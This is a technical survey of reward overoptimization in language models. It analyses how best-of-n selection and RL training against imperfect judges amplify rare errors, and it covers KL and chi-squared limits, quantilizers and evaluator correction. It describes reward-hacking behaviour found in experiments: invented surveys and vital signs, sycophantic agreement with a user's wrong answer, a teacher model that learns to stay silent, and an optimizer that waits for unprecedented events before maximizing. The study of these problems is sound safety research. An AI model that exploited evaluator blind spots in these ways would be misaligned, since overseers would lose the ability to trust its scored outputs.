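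Rare evaluation errors are the hardest to find by testing. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. They also show that no finite pool of test outputs can certify an evaluator for searches larger than the pool. A developer who inspects 1,000 random answers has a 90 per cent chance of missing an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but a search over 10,000 answers will probably return one.

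Ties change the calculation because selection among the top-scoring answers is random. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives its top score to four answers with true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so the selected answer has an average true value of about 0.74. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 may also give a 10 to both the invented survey and the best honest answer. As n grows, the chance of returning the error then approaches the error's share of the answers that score 10, rather than 100%.

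When a judge only passes or fails answers, drawing more samples does not change the share of passing answers that are wrong on any one question, but it does change which questions get a passing answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that a passing answer is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the policy's accuracy on the question, ε is the judge's false-positive rate and ρ is the fraction of answers that pass. If a judge accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 1 per cent of passing answers are wrong on a question where half the answers pass, rising to about 64 per cent on a question where one answer in 64 passes. Human experts who rechecked passing answers for the paper also found more false positives on problems that had needed more attempts.

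A developer who keeps sampling until an answer passes will therefore collect right answers to easy questions first, then wrong answers to hard ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculated the best number of attempts for programming tasks when wrong answers carry a penalty. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number was five or fewer for all four models it examined, even if computation was free.

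### The least KL divergence that produces an error

For any method, including best-of-n and reinforcement learning, one can calculate how far a policy must move from the reference policy to produce an error with probability p. The KL divergence between the two policies splits into two parts. The first compares how often each policy makes the error. The second compares how each policy divides its probability among the outputs that contain the error, and among those that do not. This second part is never negative, and it is zero if the new policy keeps the reference policy's proportions within each group.

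The cheapest policy therefore multiplies the probability of every output containing the error by p/e, and the probability of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − e). Averaging the logarithms of these factors over the new policy's outputs gives the minimum:

KL = p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − e)].

In their proofs in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) construct policies by increasing the probability of every output above a certain score by the same factor.

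To make the error half the time, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats from the reference policy if the reference policy makes it once in a hundred outputs, and at least 6.2 nats if once in a million. But one nat is enough to raise a one-in-a-million error to nearly one output in ten.

Best-of-n uses about twice the minimum KL to reach even odds of returning an error. For the one-in-a-hundred error, it needs 69 samples, which gives a KL of 3.2 nats. For the one-in-a-million error, it needs about 693,000 samples, which gives a KL of 12.4 nats. The extra KL arises because, when none of the samples contains the error, best-of-n returns a high-ranking honest output, whereas the minimum-KL policy keeps the honest outputs in their original proportions.

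The minimum holds for every method, but it can't be used to predict how often a particular method will make the error. A policy that has moved 1.84 nats, the distance for best-of-16, could in principle make the one-in-a-hundred error more than half the time, but best-of-16 makes it 15 per cent of the time.

### What a better evaluator buys

A better evaluator lowers e, but a small increase in selection pressure, measured in bits, can offset this. If e halves, doubling n restores almost exactly the old chance of returning the error and adds only about one bit to the KL of best-of-n. If the evaluator's errors become a thousand times rarer, about ten more bits offset the improvement. For the lowest-KL policy that makes the error half the time, each halving of e adds only half a bit.

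The increase looks very different when measured in computation, because ten more bits of selection by best-of-n require about a thousand times as many samples for every answer delivered. Few developers would use that much computation, so a large reduction in e gives real protection against best-of-n at any realistic budget.

Reinforcement learning is harder to assess because it can accumulate a large KL without drawing that many samples for each prompt. But it still has to sample an error before rewarding it. The longest of Wang's training runs scored 16,000 attempts, which would have had only a 1.6 per cent chance of including a one-in-a-million error if the policy had not changed. Because the policy does change during training, the true chance may be much higher.

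The calculation also does not determine how much more capable an evaluator must be to halve e. A small improvement might remove nearly all of its errors, or a large one might not fix a particular blind spot. For example, if the judge never checks whether surveys exist, better moral reasoning will not make the invented survey less effective.

### Scores as true value plus error

So far an output has either contained a serious error or not. Most evaluators misjudge every output by some amount, so a more general model writes the proxy score as

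S = V + X,

where V is the true value and X is the evaluator's error. The simplest version assumes that V and X are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 outputs scores about 4.6. Since V and X contribute equally to the variation in scores, they contribute equally to the winning score, about 2.3 each. The winner's score is therefore about twice its true value, but the winner is still much better than a typical output. Selecting directly on true value would have produced a winner with a true value of about 3.2.

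More search continues to help, with the average true value of the selected output rising from 1.1 for the best of ten to 3.4 for the best of a million. The growth is slow because the highest of n normal draws rises roughly as √(2 ln n) (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*). The overstatement grows at the same rate as the true value, so exploitation increases with every extra sample but overoptimization never begins.

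The overstatement is called the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for people choosing between business projects. In the paper's simplest example, three projects all have a true value of zero, and an analyst's estimate of each is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the project with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten projects, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

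Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the disappointment is never negative on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate. On average, the truly best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

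Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler recalculated the disappointment as 0.54 for three projects with true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the best project chosen 73 per cent of the time. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the disappointment falls to 0.07. Errors that all the options share also matter less, because they can leave the ranking unchanged.

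Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount high estimates, which Yudkowsky also considers. In the equal-variance model, this halves every score. The developer then has an accurate estimate of the winner's true value, but the ranking is unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same output. Discounting changes the choice only in cases like Yudkowsky's ten actions, where the agent knows which estimates are unreliable.

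A similar bias arises when a developer accepts any change that appears to be an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. Measurements of this change are correct on average, but those that show an improvement overestimate the effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. The developer therefore sees an average gain of about 0.5 standard deviations when the change actually causes a loss of 1.

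### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on the shape of the error distribution, particularly how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, one output in a thousand also contains a glitch that adds 10 to its score, regardless of its true value. The average true value of the winner then changes as follows.

| n | Without glitches | With glitches |
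|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 150 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

As the pool grows, true value rises until outputs with glitches begin to appear, and then falls. At n = 2,500 the pool usually contains two or three such outputs, and the winner is the highest-scoring of those few. True value recovers in larger pools because there are more outputs with glitches to select from. A pool of a million outputs contains about a thousand of them, all with the same bonus, so selecting among them works as well as selecting from a thousand ordinary outputs.

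If there were also rarer glitches with larger bonuses, and still rarer ones with even larger bonuses, this recovery would never get far. A *heavy-tailed* distribution has this property. Its probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, while for a *light-tailed* distribution that probability falls at least as fast as some exponential.

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by asking how an output is most likely to reach a very high score. Suppose the score is the sum of true value V and error X, both standard normal, and must reach 6. The probability density of a combination is proportional to exp(−V²/2 − X²/2). The exponent is −9 if V and X are both 3, but −18 if one is 6 and the other is 0, which makes the density about 8,000 times lower. High scores therefore come from a combination of true value and error.

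If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, the even split gives an exponent of about −3.5 and the lopsided one about −2.4, so the lopsided combination is now more likely. A very high score then nearly always comes almost entirely from one source. If errors have the heavier tail, that source is error, and the winner's true value is close to that of a random output.

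Kwa and Thomas prove that as a score threshold t increases, the average true value of the outputs scoring above it returns to the reference policy's average. The result requires true value V and error X to be independent, V to have a finite average, and the tail of X to be heavier than the tail of V by more than a factor proportional to t. X must also be *subexponential*, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. If instead large errors become rare faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold grows without limit as t increases.

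Gui and colleagues prove corresponding results for best-of-n when true value has a maximum. With normal errors, the expected true value of the selected sample approaches that maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, the gain over the average disappears in the limit.

The limit may lie far beyond any search a developer would run. Gui and colleagues also simulated selection with up to 512 samples and errors from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when its parameter ν is smaller. With ν between 2.5 and 6, true value peaked and declined within 512 samples in every setting they tried. With ν = 30, it was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually fall, so a rising curve is weak evidence about how a larger search would perform.

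Measurements of real evaluators are also limited by sample size. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 outputs from a language model and found that the scores were approximately normal. This suggests light-tailed errors, but a sample of that size will usually miss errors rarer than one in 16,000.

Kwa and Thomas called the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic Goodhart". One commenter objected to the name because the outcome is only as bad as not selecting at all. Kwa and Thomas replied that an alignment method that adds nothing to the original model has failed, and that for a very powerful system even a random outcome could be a disaster. The commenter seems right about ordinary best-of-n use, where the worst case is wasted computation. A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent the heavy-tailed outcome in training.

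### When errors depend on true value

The conclusion that selection can do no worse than a random choice assumes that errors are independent of true value. Under that assumption, for any given size of error, an output with a higher true value is more likely to pass the threshold, so selection cannot lower the average true value. But evaluators often make larger errors on some kinds of output than on others, and one reviewer of the Kwa and Thomas post found independence implausible for this reason. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but extremely skilful manipulation in a proposal would break the usual connection between its quality and the expert's opinion. Kwa and Thomas agreed that independence fails in practice and said they had wanted to show how a bad outcome could occur even when it holds.

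An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how fragile the good result is. Suppose true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre outputs, with true values between −1 and 1, the evaluator's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. For all others, the evaluator is exactly right. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it tends to zero, because an output worth 10 is much rarer than a mediocre output with an error large enough to score 10. An evaluator with the same error distribution for every output would do much better, since its errors would also raise the scores of some excellent outputs. Making an evaluator more accurate on the best outputs can therefore make selection worse if it remains inaccurate on the rest.

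Selection does worse than random choice if the evaluator's errors are largest for bad outputs. Gui and colleagues show that when errors are normally distributed and their size varies with output quality, best-of-n ends up selecting outputs of the quality that the evaluator judges most erratically. In the most severe of their simulations where the worst outputs had the largest errors, the true value of the selected output fell below that of random selection within 512 samples. One failing evaluator still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. On moral questions, a judge may score conventional answers reliably but strange arguments erratically, and most strange arguments are bad. Selection would then favour the strange arguments, even if the judge gave them lower scores on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it *weak* Goodhart's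 law when optimization becomes useless and *strong* Goodhart's law when it becomes harmful.

Yano and colleagues apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. They assume that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

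n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²].

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7 if the difference in means is 1 and about 3,000 if it is 2. In this model, a moderately better evaluator can therefore withstand a much larger search, which is a much more hopeful result than that of the one-bit calculation. The two results are consistent because widening the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers halves the frequency of high-scoring wrong answers many times over. The more hopeful result applies if an evaluator's errors come from general imprecision that shrinks as it improves, but not if they come from a specific blind spot that remains after the improvement.

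The evidence is mixed on which pattern real reward models follow. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition under which accuracy eventually declines. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model and found only six, all in code generation, in which the top-scoring eighth of answers had a below-average share of correct ones. That study had only 32 answers per prompt, so it could not have detected errors that appear only with more answers.

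### Changing evaluators and unreachable errors

These calculations assume that the evaluator stays fixed during the search. If developers retrain it between rounds, each round has its own e, and the formulas apply only within a round. If the evaluator's scores vary between runs, scoring the winner again gives an estimate free of the luck that helped it win, and averaging several scores for each candidate before choosing reduces the number of lucky winners. Neither step removes an error that the evaluator repeats on every run.

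Reinforcement learning also changes the policy, so 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ with the value of e from before training can greatly underestimate how often an error appears. The minimum KL remains valid because it depends only on the first and last policies. The value-plus-error results may not apply, because training can change the mixture of outputs in ways that selecting high scores alone would not.

Finally, selection can make an error common only if the original model has some chance of producing it. If e is zero, best-of-n never returns the error, and neither does any policy at a finite KL from the original model. Language models give some probability to almost any text, so what usually matters in practice is how small e is. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha scored highly, whether or not a language model was likely to write them. The best one scored 2.24,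 against an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary outputs, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about exp(−1,340), so best-of-n would in practice never find it. A policy that produced it in 1 per cent of outputs would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. By the minimum-KL formula, producing it half the time would take about 669 nats.

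## What bounded search and regularization can guarantee

If enough search will find outputs that an imperfect evaluator wrongly scores highly, a developer can search less, either by drawing fewer samples or by adding a KL penalty during training. How much safer this is depends on what the limit restricts. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy can differ by a factor of several hundred in how often they make a rare error.

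### The factor-n bound

Best-of-n can return an output y only if y is among the n samples. If the reference policy produces y with probability π₀(y), the chance that y is among them is at most n π₀(y). Best-of-n therefore makes y at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The same limit holds for any group of outputs, such as all the answers that cite an invented survey.

If an output's harm is never negative, the expected harm from best-of-n is at most n times the expected harm from a single sample. For example, if the reference policy gives disastrous advice once in 10 million answers, best-of-64 gives it at most once in about 156,000.

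This guarantee does not depend on the evaluator. It holds even if the evaluator is designed to pick the worst answer in every pool. The bound is therefore the same whether the evaluator is much weaker than the policy, equally capable, or much stronger.

The bound is useful for rare, disastrous errors but not for common ones. If one answer in 50 contains an error, the bound for best-of-64 is 64/50, or 128 per cent, which rules out nothing. To use the bound, the developer must also know how often the reference policy makes harmful errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error occurs less than once in 10 million answers, the developer needs about 30 million test answers without that error, and somebody must be able to recognize it.

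### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, built a method around this kind of guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Instead of maximizing the proxy score, a quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by that score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the reference policy, and it reaches that limit if all the harmful outputs are in the top tenth.

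The random draw matters. A system that accepts any output above a threshold could still choose the most dangerous acceptable output every time.

Taylor also proved that if a safety limit prevents any output's probability from rising by more than a factor of t, the policy with the highest average proxy score is the quantilizer with q = 1/t. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains this result. Best-of-n does nearly as well. With t = 64, the quantilizer's outputs average the 99.2nd percentile of proxy score, and best-of-64's average the 98.5th.

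In the comments on *explained simply quantilizers*, one reader asked whether a superintelligence could defeat the method by generating thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. Another replied that the options come from a model of what trusted people would do, so the system choosing among them does not control the list. The first reader also suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth. This has the same tenfold limit and would avoid errors that occur only in the highest-scoring actions. The second reader expected most lower bands to contain bad actions too.

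### Repeated selection

These limits apply to a single selection, and they can multiply when selections build on one another. Suppose an agent performs a ten-step task and chooses each step by best-of-4. A particular sequence of steps can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely, so the low limit at each step gives little protection against harm that comes from the sequence as a whole. If each selection is instead a separate episode and the harms add up, the total harm stays within n times the original.

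Training can compound selection in the same way. If a model learns to imitate its own best-of-16 outputs perfectly, taking the best of 16 samples from the new model is equivalent to taking the best of 256 from the original. After five rounds, the model behaves like best-of-1,048,576, although no round drew more than 16 samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning also builds on its earlier steps, so a developer needs to limit the total change, usually measured by KL.

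### How much weaker a KL limit is

Best-of-1,350 has a KL of about 6.2 nats from the base policy. By the factor-n bound, it returns an error that the base policy makes once in a million samples at most 0.14 per cent of the time. A policy that makes this error half the time can also have a KL of 6.2 nats, which is the minimum for that error rate. A limit on KL therefore permits both policies, although the second makes the error about 370 times as often as the first.

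The second policy makes the error 500,000 times as likely and every other output half as likely. The KL divergence is still a moderate 6.2 because it averages the logarithms of these factors, 13.1 and −0.7.

If true value lies between 0 and 1, a KL limit still guarantees, by Pinsker's inequality, that the average true value changes by at most √(KL/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the inequality to limit how much selection can improve true value, and the same limit applies to a decline. The average can change by at most 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which is no restriction.

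### The policy that a KL penalty produces

A KL limit permits some bad policies, but training does not necessarily find them. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy for the training objective has a simple form. If S(y) is the proxy score of output y and β the strength of the penalty, it is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(S(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called the *tilted policy*. To see why it is optimal, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

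average S − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π_β. Real training only approximates π_β.

The tilt is exponential in the score, so a rare error can abruptly come to make up most of the outputs. Suppose the reference policy makes an error once in a million outputs, and the evaluator gives that error a higher score than every other output, all of which score the same. The tilted policy then makes the error at the following rates.

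| Score advantage of the error, divided by β | Share of outputs containing it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

An error that occurs with probability e in the reference policy becomes as likely as not when its advantage reaches about β ln(1/e), which is 13.8β for a one-in-a-million error. If a better judge makes such errors a thousand times rarer, the advantage needed rises by only 6.9β. If the judge instead overrates the error by half as much, the developer can halve β at the same risk. A KL penalty therefore protects mainly against errors that the evaluator overrates slightly, while the factor-n bound protects against all rare errors, however highly the evaluator scores them.

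If scores have a fixed range, the tilted policy can also raise an output's probability only by a limited factor. With scores between 0 and 1, that factor is at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Scores without a fixed range may have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if proxy scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL. These policies very rarely produce outputs with extremely high scores, which raise the average.

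Suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time gains about 15 points on average, at a KL of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in every 100,000 outputs gains the same 15 points at a KL of 0.0003 nats. Other policies can achieve an arbitrarily large gain at an arbitrarily small KL, so no value of β prevents this. The constant Z is infinite in this case, so the tilted policy doesn't exist.

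If the extreme scores come from the evaluator's errors, the second policy's average true value is about the same as the reference policy's, unless the rare outputs on which they differ are extraordinarily good or bad. The two policies behave alike in all but one output in 100,000.

The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. In the earlier case, where true value and error are both standard normal, the tilted policy raises the average of each to 1/β, at a KL of 1/β² nats, so average true value rises without limit as β falls toward zero. At β = 0.5, true value averages 2 and the score averages 4, with a KL of 4 nats.

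Kwa and colleagues tested which case describes real reward models. The scores of ordinary model outputs looked normally distributed, and they also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. On these, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters again gave roughly normally distributed scores. The scores from Starling 7B-alpha were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Even a targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence.

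This evidence favours light tails. With light-tailed, independent errors, however, overoptimization should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it in their reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, because text that activates a reward model's faults is often bad. They also allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. In any case, they conclude that a KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

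The theorem proves that catastrophic policies exist, but not that training reaches them. A bounded score rules them out, and many language-model judges score on a fixed scale. But with a scale from 1 to 10 and β = 0.1, the tilted policy can still multiply relative probabilities by up to e⁹⁰, so a bounded score gives practical protection only if β is large enough relative to the score's range.

### A reference policy that only imitates

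All of these limits measure change from the reference policy, so they protect people only if the reference policy is safe. A developer may trust a group of human experts, but the reference policy is a model trained to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation model while moving very far from the experts.

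Suppose the experts never invent a survey, but a model trained on their answers does so in one answer out of a thousand, because it had too few examples to learn that they never do. An optimized policy with the same output distribution as the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite KL divergence from the experts, because it sometimes does something they never do.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. In a situation it has never encountered, this imitator cannot rule out that the experts would switch to some simple new behaviour. Maximizing the score is one such behaviour, because a short program can describe it. An optimizer can therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then start maximizing the score. The KL in bits is at most about the length of a program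 that describes the event, the objective and the target score, however long the behaviour continues. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complicated, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played the student, and a policy trained from another copy played the teacher. The teacher earned a higher reward when a small sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. The researchers built the policy so that its total KL over a conversation of up to 256 tokens could not exceed a fixed budget.

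With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the KL, and continuing the pattern added little more. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence, but less reliably. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model to the 10-nat policy 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat policy 89 per cent of the time.

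A limit of 10 nats for a whole conversation allows a policy to always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations features a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They also found that, with the same total budget, the teacher was silent about as often in longer conversations at 10 nats and more often at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. A developer who monitors only KL per token could miss this.

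The experiment shows what a policy can achieve within a modest KL budget when the behaviour is simple and easy to continue. It does not test an equally capable evaluator, since a sentiment classifier is far less capable than Mixtral and cheerful replies are a poor measure of teaching.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the experts and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true model of the experts is in the set, any policy within a given KL of the cautious imitator is also within that KL of the experts. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

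Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation, which measures how much probability has moved in all, is worse than limiting KL. The best policy under a total variation limit raises the probability of only the highest-scoring actions, where exploitation is most likely. A KL limit at least rules out actions that the reference policy never takes, because KL becomes infinite if the new policy might take one.

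### Charging more for large increases in probability

A better candidate is *chi-squared divergence*. It averages the factor by which optimization changes an output's probability, not the factor's logarithm. Let

C = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the optimized policy's outputs,

so that chi-squared divergence is C − 1. For best-of-n without ties, C = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Best-of-1,350 has a C of about 675, while the policy that makes the one-in-a-million error half the time has a C of about 250,000. Chi-squared separates two policies that KL treats as equal.

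C also relates the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs to its accuracy after optimization. Let η be the root-mean-square error of the proxy score on the reference policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error on the optimized policy's outputs is at most η√C. If η is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 16, the mean absolute error is at most 0.2. The bound can be tight. If an evaluator is wrong by a full point on one output in a million and right on the rest, η is 0.001, and a policy with C = 250,000 can have a mean absolute error of about 0.5.

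*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to bound how well any method can do with an imperfect evaluator. The paper compares the method's true value with that of a good policy, whose own C measures how rarely the reference policy produces such good outputs. For any method, there are cases where its true value falls short of the good policy's by at least a quarter of η√C.

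The guarantee for best-of-n is weaker. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most C/n + η√n. The first term falls as n grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good output, but the second rises because the search reaches more of the evaluator's errors. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to η^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to η. Making the evaluator's errors a thousand times smaller therefore reduces the guaranteed shortfall for best-of-n only about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the shortfall is this large for every n, so a sharper proof could not remove the gap.

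One alternative to best-of-n sampling draws from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. It sets a cutoff score and accepts each output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Above the cutoff, an output's probability therefore rises linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of β = 0.1, no output can become more than about ten times as likely as under the original model, compared with about 22,000 times for a KL penalty with the same β. Drawing more samples brings the method closer to its target policy without shifting that target towards higher scores.

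On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. True value under the new method can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level. However, to choose the best β, a developer would need to know η and C, which both involve true value.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also proved that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee an improvement in true value. One such guarantee needs only the correlation ρ between proxy score and true value on the reference policy's outputs. Measure both in standard deviations, and split the proxy score into a part that follows true value and an uncorrelated remainder. The average of the remainder can shift by at most √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1)), so

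gain in true value ≥ [gain in proxy score − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))] / ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and scores are normally distributed. Keeping the better half of outputs raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations with C = 2, which guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.25. Keeping the top tenth raises the score by 1.75 with C = 10, but the subtracted term is then 1.8, so the bound no longer guarantees a gain. True value may still improve a great deal, by about 1.4 if it is jointly normal with the score. The bound is lower because it covers every pattern of error with the same correlation, including the worst.

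For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to how often the agent reaches each situation, not just to its choice of action in each one, because a small change in action can lead to a very different situation. This version gave higher true reward in all the test environments. Results were also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty with chi-squared than with KL.

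### Finding the point at which to stop

A developer who can measure true value on some outputs can search directly for the best amount of selection. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this *hedging*. They state that as n increases in best-of-n, true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n.

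The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose the evaluator ranks bad answers in the bottom half and good answers above them, except for a band of bad answers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer then rises to 93 per cent at n = 8, falls to 30 per cent at n = 250 and rises again to 99 per cent at n = 5,000. The theorem's single turning point does hold if average true value changes direction at most once as the score increases, which is plausible for many evaluators but needs checking.

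Khalaf and colleagues also consider gentler selection rules. In *soft best-of-n*, the developer draws n samples and picks one at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to win. Aminian and colleagues found that this softening helps mostly when the evaluator is poor. In *best-of-Poisson*, the number of samples is random, which brings the result within 0.007 nats of KL of the tilted policy at the same average score, without any training. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the setting with the highest true value, using outputs for which both the evaluator's score and the true value are available.

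### Correcting the evaluator before optimizing

A developer with a few reliable labels could also use them to repair the evaluator. Ordinary outputs from the reference policy rarely include the errors that optimization will amplify, so *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing which outputs to label by *envelope sampling*. For each output, the method finds the highest probability that a policy would assign to it after training against any corrected evaluator reasonably close to the present one. It then samples outputs for labelling in proportion to these probabilities.

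If the reference policy produces K equally likely bad outputs with total probability e, correcting them one by one takes on the order of (K ln K)/e labels with ordinary sampling, but only on the order of K ln K with envelope sampling. No other way of choosing the outputs does substantially better than envelope sampling.

One experiment used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, as policy and judge. The policy answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the researchers prompted the judge to reward agreement with the user. The policy initially gave the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. Tilting it towards the judge's scores raised this to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary outputs left the error rate above 33 per cent, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1 per cent. The experiment shows that equal capability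 gives no protection against a flaw in what the judge was told to reward. It is weak evidence of how often judges as capable as the policy fail, because the researchers deliberately gave the judge this flaw and the policy could choose between only two answers.

A more realistic experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes, with an 8-billion-parameter judge scoring their completeness. The judge overvalued notes with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure. Dandapanthula and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent when the eight were ordinary outputs, but lowered it to 1.0 per cent when they came from envelope sampling. A language model labelled the notes in place of physicians.

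The method's guarantee assumes that the original judge is already fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually cannot verify. If the judge has a large error where the method does not predict one, the labels may not reveal it.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Correcting errors one at a time doesn't show how much a developer would have to specify before unlimited optimization became safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a minimum, measured in bits of information about what the designer wants. Their agent knows its environment and pursues outcomes according to a fixed proxy. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a chosen safety threshold, set between the value of an untrained agent's behaviour and the much lower value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal.

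The minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, divided by a, where a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any specific outcome. If a is small, a list of a few safe outcomes is not enough, because the agent will probably be unable to achieve any of them. The proxy must rank enough alternatives to include a safe one that the agent can achieve.

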